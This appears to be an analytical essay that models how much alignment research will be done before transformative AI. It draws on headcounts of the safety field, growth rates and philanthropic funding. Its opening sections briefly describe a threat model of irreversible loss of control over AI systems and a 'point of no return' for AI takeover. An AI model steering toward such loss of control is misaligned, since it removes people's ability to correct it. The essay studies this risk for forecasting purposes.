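# Projecting the growth of alignment research effort before transformative AI

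## What a projection of alignment effort measures

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most datasets count a wider category, technical AI safety, which also includes interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous behaviour. The field is small, with hundreds of full-time researchers in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project*, its grant programme for the field, that the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI depend on powerful systems reliably acting as people intend.

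Whether researchers will meet that condition in time depends partly on how much research gets done. A projection of alignment effort is an estimate of how much alignment research people, and increasingly AI systems, will have done by the time transformative AI arrives. Anyone who estimates the probability of solving alignment relies on such a projection, often without writing it down.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers took it to mean something much smaller. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effect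 of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still open to dispute because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, it is far from obvious which advances in AI would cause a change that large.

### Why arrival acts as a deadline

Engineers normally build something, watch it fail and repair it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that this may not work for AI systems more powerful than their makers, because losing control of them would be irreversible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals people at almost all cognitive tasks.) A developer would therefore need to forecast, before such systems arrive, whether alignment is on track, and halt if it is not.

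The deadline for alignment research may fall before transformative AI arrives. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo places it at a "point of no return", when people working on AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That could come years before the usual milestones, such as world output doubling within four years. The follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the point of no return as an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future, quite possibly before economic growth visibly speeds up.

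Others think the deadline is less strict. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who expects developers to be able to fail at alignment many times and learn from it. The argument is that no single model should gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. If that is right, research done after transformative AI arrives can still help, and a projection that stops at arrival understates the chance of success.

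The arrival date and the amount of alignment effort are also linked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a toy model by Carlsmith in which safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while frontier research pushes capabilities upward. Developers who race spend less time at each capability level and shift people and computing power away from safety, so expected safety progress is lower at every level. The projections below take the arrival date as an input, which keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves out this link.

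### Money, labour and output

"Effort" can mean money spent, labour done or useful research produced. If a foundation doubles its grant to a group of ten alignment researchers, and the group uses the increase to match the salaries that AI companies pay, spending doubles but labour stays the same. If the group instead hires ten graduates when its two senior members already have all the projects they can supervise, labour doubles but the amount of useful research may barely change. It may even fall for a while, as the senior members give up research time to answer questions.

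*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast a philanthropist should spend, and it separates some of these quantities. In the model, spending adds to a stock of research, which, together with influence over AI developers, determines the chance of success. The yearly addition to the stock is assumed to rise with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling spending multiplies that addition by only 1.23. Cook's 90% range for the exponent, 0.1 to 0.6, gives multiples from 1.07 to 1.5, though Cook admitted to sometimes spending no more than five minutes thinking about a parameter. The model still merges labour with output, because its research stock includes both skilled researchers and technical knowledge.

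Computing power is another input, and adding more may not increase knowledge proportionally either. The calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling the share of compute that goes to safety research makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Gan (2026) concedes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

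Research output has no agreed measure, so a projection has to count inputs. The most useful unit is the researcher-year, which is one full-time equivalent (FTE) working for a year. Spending is easier to find in public records, but it rises with salaries even when the amount of research doesn't. The estimate of how much alignment research is needed has to use the same unit as the projection.

### Effort rate, cumulative effort and required effort

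The effort rate, e(t), is the amount of alignment research being done per year at time t. It includes AI labour, meaning research by AI systems, converted into human researcher-years where that is possible. Cumulative effort, C(T), is all the alignment research done up to date T. If C₀ is the stock of past work and time runs from today, then

C(T) = C₀ + ∫₀ᵀ e(t) dt

The sum should include past research effort because old results remain usable. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, counted past and future work together when estimating the total resources a problem will receive, and weighted them by relevance. The plain integral is unweighted, so a researcher-year today counts the same as one in the final month. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave reasons why either could be worth less than the other. Early researchers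 may work on the wrong problem, and late ones may run out of time for steps that must be done in sequence.

Required effort, D, is the unknown total of research needed to solve alignment. In an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposed a simplification that treats D as a threshold, with the problem unsolved below D and solved at D. Partial progress on alignment surely has some value. In Gan's model, the monthly risk of catastrophe falls gradually as safety knowledge accumulates, but a regulator's limit on that risk creates a threshold again. In Gan's scenario, the unprotected final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months with all of a lab's compute in safety research, and the lab has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no allocation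 of compute can meet both the limit and the deadline.

Nobody knows D for alignment as a whole, so a forecaster needs a probability distribution over it. Let F(x) be the probability that required effort is at most x. The completion probability is the probability that cumulative effort reaches required effort before transformative AI arrives. If it arrives at date T, the completion probability is F(C(T)).

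T is uncertain as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of arrival dates as plausible, including dates before 2030. So the last step is to average over dates, weighting each by its probability p(T):

Completion probability = ∫ p(T) · F(C(T)) dT

Cook and Corlouer average in the same way. Using one central date instead can mislead. For example, someone who gives even odds to transformative AI arriving in two years and in twenty would plan for year eleven, when they don't expect it to arrive.

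### Why the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort

The usual choice for F is a log-uniform distribution, in which every tenfold range of required effort is equally likely. Suppose alignment will take somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years (figures chosen only for easy arithmetic). That span contains four tenfold ranges, and each gets a probability of 25%: 100 to 1,000, then 1,000 to 10,000, and so on. If x is the bottom of the span and y the top, the chance that a total of z researcher-years is enough is

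F(z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years therefore adds as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. An extra researcher-year adds a tenth as much on top of 10,000 as on top of 1,000.

The argument for this shape rests on ignorance of how hard a problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* applies it to one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can place even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should seem more than 30% likely. When a person is that uncertain, their beliefs form a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and a flat box approximates it tolerably well. In the essay's example, the box is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

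Past failure changes the numbers. If researchers have already done 1,000 researcher-years of work without solving the problem, required effort must be higher than that. The lowest range drops out, the other three rise to a third each, and the formula becomes

F(C(T)) = log(C(T)/C₀) / log(y/C₀)

After the update, the completion probability depends only on the ratio of final effort to past effort and on the upper limit y. Doubling the total adds 10 percentage points, up from 7.5 before the update. Averaging the probability over possible arrival dates gives a lower figure than calculating it at the average date. For example, if the field does a steady 500 researcher-years a year and arrival is equally likely in two years or in twenty, the completion probability is 10% in the first case and about 35% in the second, an average of 22%. At the midpoint of eleven years, it would be 27%.

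Knowledge of the problem can easily give a forecaster reason to reject the log-uniform assumption. If solving alignment includes a known and laborious part that takes 1,000 researcher-years, the first 999 can't produce a solution, however lucky the researchers are. Similarly, when Covid appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million was never going to get a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Cook and Corlouer preferred an S-shaped curve, on which early effort adds little and effort near the middle adds a lot. Alignment may also have no solution, so a forecaster who thinks it solvable with probability q should multiply the result by q.

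A single threshold may not describe a field made up of many problems. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt extends the analysis from one problem to a whole research area and expects logarithmic returns there too. For alignment, the log-uniform assumption is best seen as a starting point for people who know very little about D, including most forecasters. It is practical because it requires guessing only the upper limit.

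### The three trajectories

A trajectory is an assumed path of the effort rate from now until transformative AI. Forecasters mostly use one of three.

Under continued growth, effort rises by a fixed percentage g each year, so e(t) = e₀(1 + g)ᵗ, where e₀ is today's rate. This is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. At 25% a year, effort doubles about every three years. If the field has always grown at that pace, half of all alignment research done by the deadline is done in the last three years before it. Kokotajlo's point of no return therefore matters a great deal, because a deadline three years earlier halves the total. Since cumulative effort grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, and so does the completion probability. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that exponential growth lasts until the work is needed, which he thought was probably unrealistic.

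Flattening means that the effort rate follows an S-curve, with growth slowing until effort levels off at some ceiling before the deadline. Ord wrote that a movement's numbers can grow by double-digit percentages until the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and then start to plateau. Once effort levels off, each year adds the same number of researcher-years to a growing total, so each year raises the completion probability by less than the one before. Growth that slows without stopping doesn't count as flattening. For example, Cook and Corlouer let the growth of philanthropic capital fall from 20% a year towards 8.5%, so the capital still grows exponentially in the end.

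In an emergency surge, effort jumps shortly before the deadline because AI looks imminent. The effort rate follows a baseline b(t), either growing or flat, until L years before arrival, and then runs at m times the baseline. The extra research is (m − 1) times what the baseline would have produced in those L years, so a tenfold surge that lasts one year on a flat baseline adds nine ordinary years of work. Cook and Corlouer include a version based on spending, in which the funder learns from a "fire alarm" how far off AGI is and then spends a set fraction of the remaining capital. Effort in the other two trajectories depends on the calendar date, whereas a surge depends on people seeing the deadline coming. If they misjudge the date or get no warning, effort stays at the baseline.

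The question is how much the completion probability moves when only the trajectory changes, with today's effort rate, the past stock, the distribution of required effort and the arrival dates all held fixed. For a given arrival date the log-uniform assumption makes the answer short. If trajectory A produces cumulative effort C_A and trajectory B produces C_B, both below the upper limit y, the two completion probabilities differ by

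log(C_A/C_B) / log(y/C₀)

If the amount of research needed to solve alignment is equally likely to fall in any of three remaining tenfold ranges, a trajectory that yields twice as much research raises the chance of doing enough by 10 percentage points, and one that yields ten times as much raises it by 33. With six ranges, the gains are 5 and 17 points.

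## How many people work on alignment and how fast that number has grown

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed counts of people working in the field, in 2022 and September 2025. Both counts cover technical AI safety and give a separate figure for non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

### Two counts, three years apart

In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in AI safety. Most other estimates from around that time were lower. Vox put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 50 in 2020, a 2021 presentation put it below 100, and several writers in 2022 gave figures between 100 and 200. McAleese included more kinds of researchers, which explains part of the gap. About 80 of the 300 technical FTEs were independent researchers, academics or trainees outside the listed organisations.

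McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical researchers since 2000, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year. Extrapolated, the curve reaches 484 researchers in 2025 and 1,000 around 2028.

The 2025 list has 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A second version, which seems to include some corrections, has 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The 2022 curve was therefore about a fifth too low for technical staff. A new curve, fitted to data from 2010 to 2025, gives growth of 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% for organisations. The headline counts alone give a faster rate for technical FTEs of 27% a year, from 300 in 2022 to 620 in 2025.

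Non-technical work, by contrast, grew roughly linearly, although growth picked up around 2023. McAleese described this as roughly 30% growth a year, which must be an average because linear growth is a smaller percentage each year. The headline counts, 100 and then 489, would imply 70% a year, but some of that rise depends on who is counted. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from transformative AI.

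Fewer than 620 people work on alignment in the narrow sense. About 125 of the technical FTEs are at organisations that McAleese classified under testing, security or forecasting, and about 120 more are classified under interpretability. Without the first group, about 500 people remain, and without both, about 375. The lower figure is probably too low, because much interpretability research aims at alignment and McAleese classified all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability.

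### What the list leaves out

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, and then visited their websites. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each group's published output, and called the final number for each organisation an intuitive guess. The list has some small errors that are easy to find. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10, but someone who works there put its technical staff at about 18.

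The bigger problem is that the list covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It leaves out a university researcher who spends half the week on new alignment methods but calls it language model research. Academic groups account for about 125 of the FTEs, which is surely a small part of the university research relevant to alignment. The only technical entry from China is a group of 10 at Peking University. McAleese agreed with critics that the list measures staff at safety organisations and is only a proxy for the size of the field.

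These gaps make the estimated total too low. Their effect on the growth rate depends on whether the missing parts have grown faster than the rest. McAleese suspected that safety work in academia had grown faster than the new organisations, and if so, 21% understates growth. But a search made in 2025 is more likely to miss groups that closed years ago than groups that still exist, and the technical list includes only three closed organisations. Adding any that are missing would raise the early figures and lower the growth rate.

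Part of the rise from 300 in 2022 to 620 in 2025 reflects better coverage, because the 2025 search found organisations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. However, the 2022 count includes 80 people outside the listed organisations, a group the 2025 count leaves out. Excluding them lowers the 2022 figure to about 220 and raises the growth rate to 41% a year. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

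### Staff sizes carried back into the past

McAleese had no yearly headcounts, so McAleese estimated the curves from each organisation's founding date and present staff size, plus an assumption about how it grew in between. The 2022 curves assume that each organisation started with almost nobody and added staff at a steady pace, while the 2025 curves assume that it had its present size from the day it started. The 2025 series therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind for every year since 2010, when the company was founded.

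This change has a large effect. The table below applies both assumptions to the 2025 list, keeping the three closed organisations in until 2024. (The rows of the list add up to 624, slightly more than the stated total.) The last column gives estimates other people made at the time, except for the 2015 figure, which someone who was in the field recalled later.

| Year | Present size from the start | One person at the start, then steady growth | Other estimates |
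|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | at most 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | about 50 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 | under 100 |
| 2022 | 406 | 159 | 100 to 200 |
| 2023 | 542 | 252 | |
| 2024 | 625 | 414 | |
| 2025 | 624 | 624 | |
| Growth per year, 2022–2025 | 15% | 58% | |
| Researcher-years, 2010–2025 | 3,400 | 1,900 | |

Estimates of recent growth can be 15% or 58% a year for the same organisations and staff in 2025, depending on what is assumed about earlier years. The assumption in the 2025 study overstates staff numbers in the early years, which lowers the estimated growth rate. McAleese's fitted rate fell from 28% to 21% between the two studies, but the change of assumption could account for all of that fall, so it is not evidence that the field has slowed.

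The assumption of steady growth fits the other estimates much better, but it probably overstates growth in the last few years. It gives the UK's AI Security Institute one technical researcher in 2023 and 50 in 2025, although a government body with a large budget can hire dozens of people in its first year. It also assumes that the older groups kept growing until 2025, when several of them have stayed about the same size for a long time. The true growth rate for 2022 to 2025 is very likely well inside the two extremes.

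The change of assumption also explains why the figures for past years went up. The 2022 series had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 and the 2025 series has more than 100, but with the 2022 assumption, the 2025 list gives only about 34. One reader suggested that each new count adds people who had been in the field for years, and estimated from the size of past revisions that the current figure is 50 to 100% too low. That pattern would also make the growth rate too low, because the most recent years would be missing the most people. But since the change of assumption explains the increase, the revision is weak evidence of how many people are missing today, and the case for a large undercount has to rest on the known gaps in coverage of academia, China and the AI companies.

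The bottom row of the table gives a first estimate of C₀, the stock of past work. By the end of 2025, people at these organisations had done between 1,900 and 3,400 researcher-years of technical safety research. If the lower figure is right, more than half of that work was done in 2024 and 2025.

### The flat point in 2025

The last point in McAleese's chart is barely higher than the one before it, and one reader thought the curve looked more like an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese replied that the year was incomplete. The list dates from September 2025, so it can't include organisations that started later that year.

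The partial year of data for 2025 explains only part of the apparent slowdown. The list has 15 technical organisations founded in 2024, with 83 FTEs, and five founded in 2025, with 24. Scaled up to a full year, those 24 become about 34, which is still less than half the 2024 figure. New groups also take time to become visible and tend to be small at first. Both would lower the 2025 figure even if the field were growing as fast as before.

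A more basic problem is that the chart gives every organisation its present size from the start, so the curve rises only when new organisations appear, not when existing ones hire. If all 68 had doubled their staff during 2025, the chart would show higher figures for every earlier year and the same flat end. In the reconstruction above, the 2025 figure is flat because three organisations with 25 FTEs between them drop out after 2024, which offsets the 24 FTEs at new ones.

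Organisations founded between 2021 and 2023 account for about three-fifths of the FTEs on the 2025 list. This burst of foundings is consistent with both exponential growth and an S-curve near its steepest point.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

The figures for the large AI companies are the least reliable on the list. McAleese used published research agendas and papers to estimate that Anthropic had 40 safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, counting only teams that work on safety full time. One reader put the Google DeepMind team above 40. In 2023, Jan Leike reported about 20 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team alone, more than McAleese's figure for the whole company, but OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

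A 2026 count was much higher. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Olson called the companies' investment in safety roles a "rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems.

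McAleese's list has 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Replacing them with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 620 to about 910. That total is probably too high, because nobody has said what counts as a safety role in Olson's figure. As Mentat points out, alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, moderating misuse and policy work are different jobs. Someone who keeps scams off a chatbot does useful safety work but adds nothing to alignment research. Growth in the six months between the two counts would explain only a little of the fourfold gap.

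Olson's tally has no earlier edition, so it gives a headcount but no growth rate. It does show that the 2025 series probably understates growth, because McAleese's method assumes that company teams have stayed the same size since the companies began. If the companies now employ a few hundred safety researchers, most of them must have joined in the past few years.

There doesn't seem to be a full census of the field for 2026. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, several times the number of FTEs on the 2025 list. This suggests that many people want to enter the field, though senior researchers to supervise them are scarce. *Safety Research & Resources* reports the largest figure in circulation, an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, including company and academic researchers. Major AI risks include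 misuse and political questions, so this figure is only a loose upper limit for technical safety.

### What publication counts add

Papers are easier to count than people, and their dates are known, so there is no need to guess past staff sizes. *Understanding AI Alignment Research* found fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017, and more than 400 in 2022. That is over 80% growth a year, far above any plausible rate for headcount. But forum posts, which can take just an afternoon to write, grew much faster than preprints. Much of the increase probably came from people writing up smaller pieces of work in public.

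In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, running up to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, although the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

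Anthropic's decline may not be real, since the company publishes many of its alignment posts on a separate site that Finke's program didn't search. Total output is also a poor denominator, because companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific applications. A safety share calculated from publications therefore depends mostly on what else a company chooses to release. The share could also fall while the number of safety researchers rises, if the rest of the company grows faster. Finke said the analysis accurately measures something whose connection to the question of interest is doubtful, which seems fair.

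Publication patterns bear on the growth question in another way, because they suggest how output responds when the field adds people. McAleese used Lotka's law, under which the number of people who write X articles is

Y = C / Xⁿ

where C is the number who write exactly one. For the Alignment Forum the best fit was n = 2.3, with C at about 80 over six months. If n stays fixed, doubling C doubles the number of people at every level of productivity, so total output doubles too. On this view, output grows at the same rate as headcount.

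Price's law implies slower growth in output. Under this law, the square root of the number of contributors produces half the work, so 20 people would do half the research in a field of 400. If headcount grows by 21% a year, this core group grows by 10%, and so does total output if each member of the group does as much as before. Neither law comes from a study of alignment research over time, and headcount remains the better documented measure. But projections that use the growth rate of headcount as the growth rate of useful research follow Lotka's law rather than Price's, usually without stating that assumption.

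### Growth in the AI development workforce

The field's growth looks less impressive next to that of the AI companies. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in a single year, apparently 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Evans (2026). OpenAI's staff therefore roughly doubled each year between the two reports.

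Anthropic has grown even faster, from 300 employees in 2023 to an estimated 5,300, a nearly 18-fold increase. The estimate comes from dividing the company's revenue over the latest twelve months by its revenue per employee. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gave revenue per employee as $6.6 million, and total revenue was about $35 billion, based on figures that the research firm Sacra took from the same filing.

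Most of these people don't do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. One listing can lead to ten hires or none, but total headcount still overstates how fast the companies are adding people who make models more capable.

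OpenAI's 200 safety staff are about 4.4% of its 4,500 employees. If the company hired another 3,500 people in nine months and kept that share, it would gain about 155 safety staff, equal to a quarter of McAleese's 2025 list. But research makes up only 7% of openings, and at that rate 3,500 hires would include about 245 researchers of any kind. To gain 155 safety staff, OpenAI would need to assign well over half of those researchers to safety or fill many safety roles outside research, so its safety staff will probably grow more slowly than the company.

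CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. This includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy such systems, but not those who only use AI tools in other jobs. Even with Olson's figures for the companies, there is roughly one technical safety researcher in the world for every 570 AI developers in the United States. CSET also counted 331,445 job postings for such work in 2025, out of about 1.6 million since 2010. If postings grew at a constant rate over that period, 2025's share of the total implies growth of about 25% a year. Actual growth was surely less steady, so this figure is rough. The number of machine learning papers has grown faster, doubling about every two years, or 41% a year.

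The technical safety field has grown about as fast as AI development in general, and far more slowly than the companies building the most advanced models. Growth of 20 or 30% a year is ordinary for anything connected with AI in this period, so the field's growth may owe as much to the AI boom as to concern about alignment. If so, a slump in AI investment would slow it, which matters when choosing a trajectory.

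### A range for size and growth

A defensible range for technical AI safety at the end of 2026 is 800 to 2,000 FTEs. The low end is McAleese's 620 plus 15 months of growth at 21% a year. The high end is the 910 that Olson's company figures would give, plus 50% for missing academics and Chinese groups, followed by a year of growth at 40%. Alignment in the narrow sense is perhaps 60 to 80% of the total, or 500 to 1,600 FTEs.

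A reasonable estimate of growth since 2022 is 20 to 40% a year, and the best single figure is a little under 30%. McAleese's 21% is at the bottom of the range because the main fault in the method lowers it. The 41% at the top comes from comparing the two counts without the 80 people outside organisations, and better coverage in 2025 inflates it. Five years of growth at 20% would make the field two and a half times its present size, while 40% would make it more than five times as large.

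Both an exponential and the first half of an S-curve fit the existing data, so we can't tell whether growth has continued since 2023 or begun to slow. Finding out would require someone to collect headcounts for the same organisations in successive years, especially at the AI companies, where estimates differ by a factor of four.

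## How much money alignment research receives and how fast it is growing

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments all pay for alignment research, but only philanthropists publish enough data to estimate a growth rate. Their funding has recently grown much faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026, while McAleese's curve for the number of technical researchers rises by 21% a year.

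### Funding before 2025

Between 2014 and 2024, annual giving by the main AI safety funds rose by an average of about $13 million a year. By 2023, two funders dominated. Coefficient gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $33 million, mostly to AI safety.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX started a third large funder, the Future Fund, in February 2022, and by August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. In about six months the fund had given 70% as much as Coefficient gave in all of 2023, so extrapolating from mid-2022 would have greatly overestimated later funding.

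Funding from smaller sources has been unsteady too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small grants, shows that SFF gave $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funded individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Most of the growth up to 2025 therefore came from Coefficient.

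### Coefficient Giving's commitments

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and help for people who want to enter the field), according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

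Coefficient's commitments grew by a factor of 2.1 in 2025 and will grow by a factor of at least 2.8 in 2026 if the forecast holds. That is nearly sixfold growth in two years, or 144% a year. Over the same two years, the number of researchers would grow by a factor of 1.5 at 21% a year, or roughly double at 40% a year, the top of the plausible range. At the lower rate, commitments per researcher would roughly double each year.

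Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety alone rose even faster in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of the increase made up for the technical team's slow start the year before. In early 2025 the team decided that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and that the field now lacked money and talent more than research ideas. It then published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approval process and made more than 200 grants.

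In the same letter, written in March 2026, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Grantmakers' time was scarce, and he preferred to spend some of it creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, Coefficient expected its commitments to nearly triple. One $10 million grant, for an institute set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Forecasts for 2030 deserve little trust when the largest funder's expectations for its own giving changed this much in six months.

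Outsiders can't yet check the $1 billion figure, because Coefficient's public databases leave out several of the largest grants. Manifund counts $287 million of relevant grants for 2026 in those databases. It describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity. That description is probably imprecise, since Coefficient's post lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. If the total did include biosecurity, AI would get about $850 million, and the growth factor for 2026 would be 2.4.

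### The other philanthropic funders

Manifund lists 13 funders, and its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals mix completed grants with targets and count some money twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants and has its own row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, makes some of its grants through Manifund. The last of the Long-Term Future Fund's money is going mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform.

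A more important overlap is that Coefficient and SFF now share a major donor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. In 2026 Moskovitz also became SFF's second funder, supplying $29 million of the $63 million in its main round, and offered about $5 million to Lightcone Commons. It isn't clear whether Coefficient counts these gifts in its own total, so the table below leaves them out. Tallinn supplied the other $34 million of the SFF round, about the same as in 2025, so SFF's giving nearly doubled only because Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, joined it.

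| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | $1,000M | Its forecast in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target, since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | Target; over $60M raised by August |
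| SFF, without Moskovitz | $35M | $34M | Recommended grants |
| Seven smaller funders, without overlaps | $30M | $115M | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $506M | $1,799M | |

Several of the 2026 figures are weak measures of alignment funding. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give, so its total depends on their decisions. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare.

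A more cautious estimate would count the OpenAI Foundation as zero, keep Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels and include only the $60 million Astralis had raised by August. If the smaller funders also stay at their 2025 level, apart from about $38 million in new money through Lightcone Commons, the total for 2026 is $1.25 billion. Philanthropic funding would then grow by a factor of 2.5 in 2026, compared with 3.6 if everyone meets their targets. Both factors are slightly too high because the 2025 figure for Astralis is missing.

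Either total is large for this field. Manifund launched Trace, a database of grants, in August 2026, and *Announcing Trace* put all the AI safety funding it had found since 2003 at $2.8 billion. By November the figure had risen to $3.5 billion, partly because old grants are still being added. Manifund cautions that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who don't report are best guesses. Even so, at least $1.25 billion in a single year would be more than a third of the funding Trace has recorded.

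### Commitments and yearly spending

A commitment may take several years to pay out. Coefficient's recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. These grants total nearly $300 million, almost 30% of the $1 billion. Redwood will receive about $35 million a year and Epoch $23 million. Coefficient has not said how long the Resolution grant will last, but if it lasts four years, the three grants together will pay out roughly $100 million a year.

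The same adjustment can be made for the whole portfolio. Let Kₜ be the amount committed in year t, and suppose recipients spend every grant evenly over n years, starting in the year they receive it. Spending in year t is then

Sₜ = (Kₜ + Kₜ₋₁ + … + Kₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

If grants last two years, Coefficient's recipients spend about $260 million in 2025 and $680 million in 2026. If grants last three years, they spend about $510 million in 2026. Commitments in 2026 are therefore about 1.5 to 2 times that year's spending. The growth factor depends less on grant length, and is still 2.6 with two-year grants.

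This assumes that the typical grant length has stayed the same. If grants have become longer, commitments also overstate growth. In an extreme case where every 2025 grant lasted one year and every 2026 grant lasts three, spending would fall slightly, from $351 million to $333 million, even though commitments nearly tripled. Grants probably have become longer, since Coefficient has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

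However, the recipients' plans rule out the extreme case. Epoch's new grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly support has risen from less than $9 million to about $23 million. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received over $30 million of commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. It also planned a governance team, fellowships and more workshops. FAR.AI's money came from Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others, so adding its total to theirs would count the same dollars twice.

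Long grants also delay the effect of any cut. Suppose grants last three years and Coefficient's commitments fall back to $351 million in 2027 and stay there. Spending would still rise from about $510 million in 2026 to $570 million in 2027, stay at that level in 2028 and drop only in 2029. If transformative AI arrives before 2029, cutting funding next year would have little effect on how much grantees spend before it arrives.

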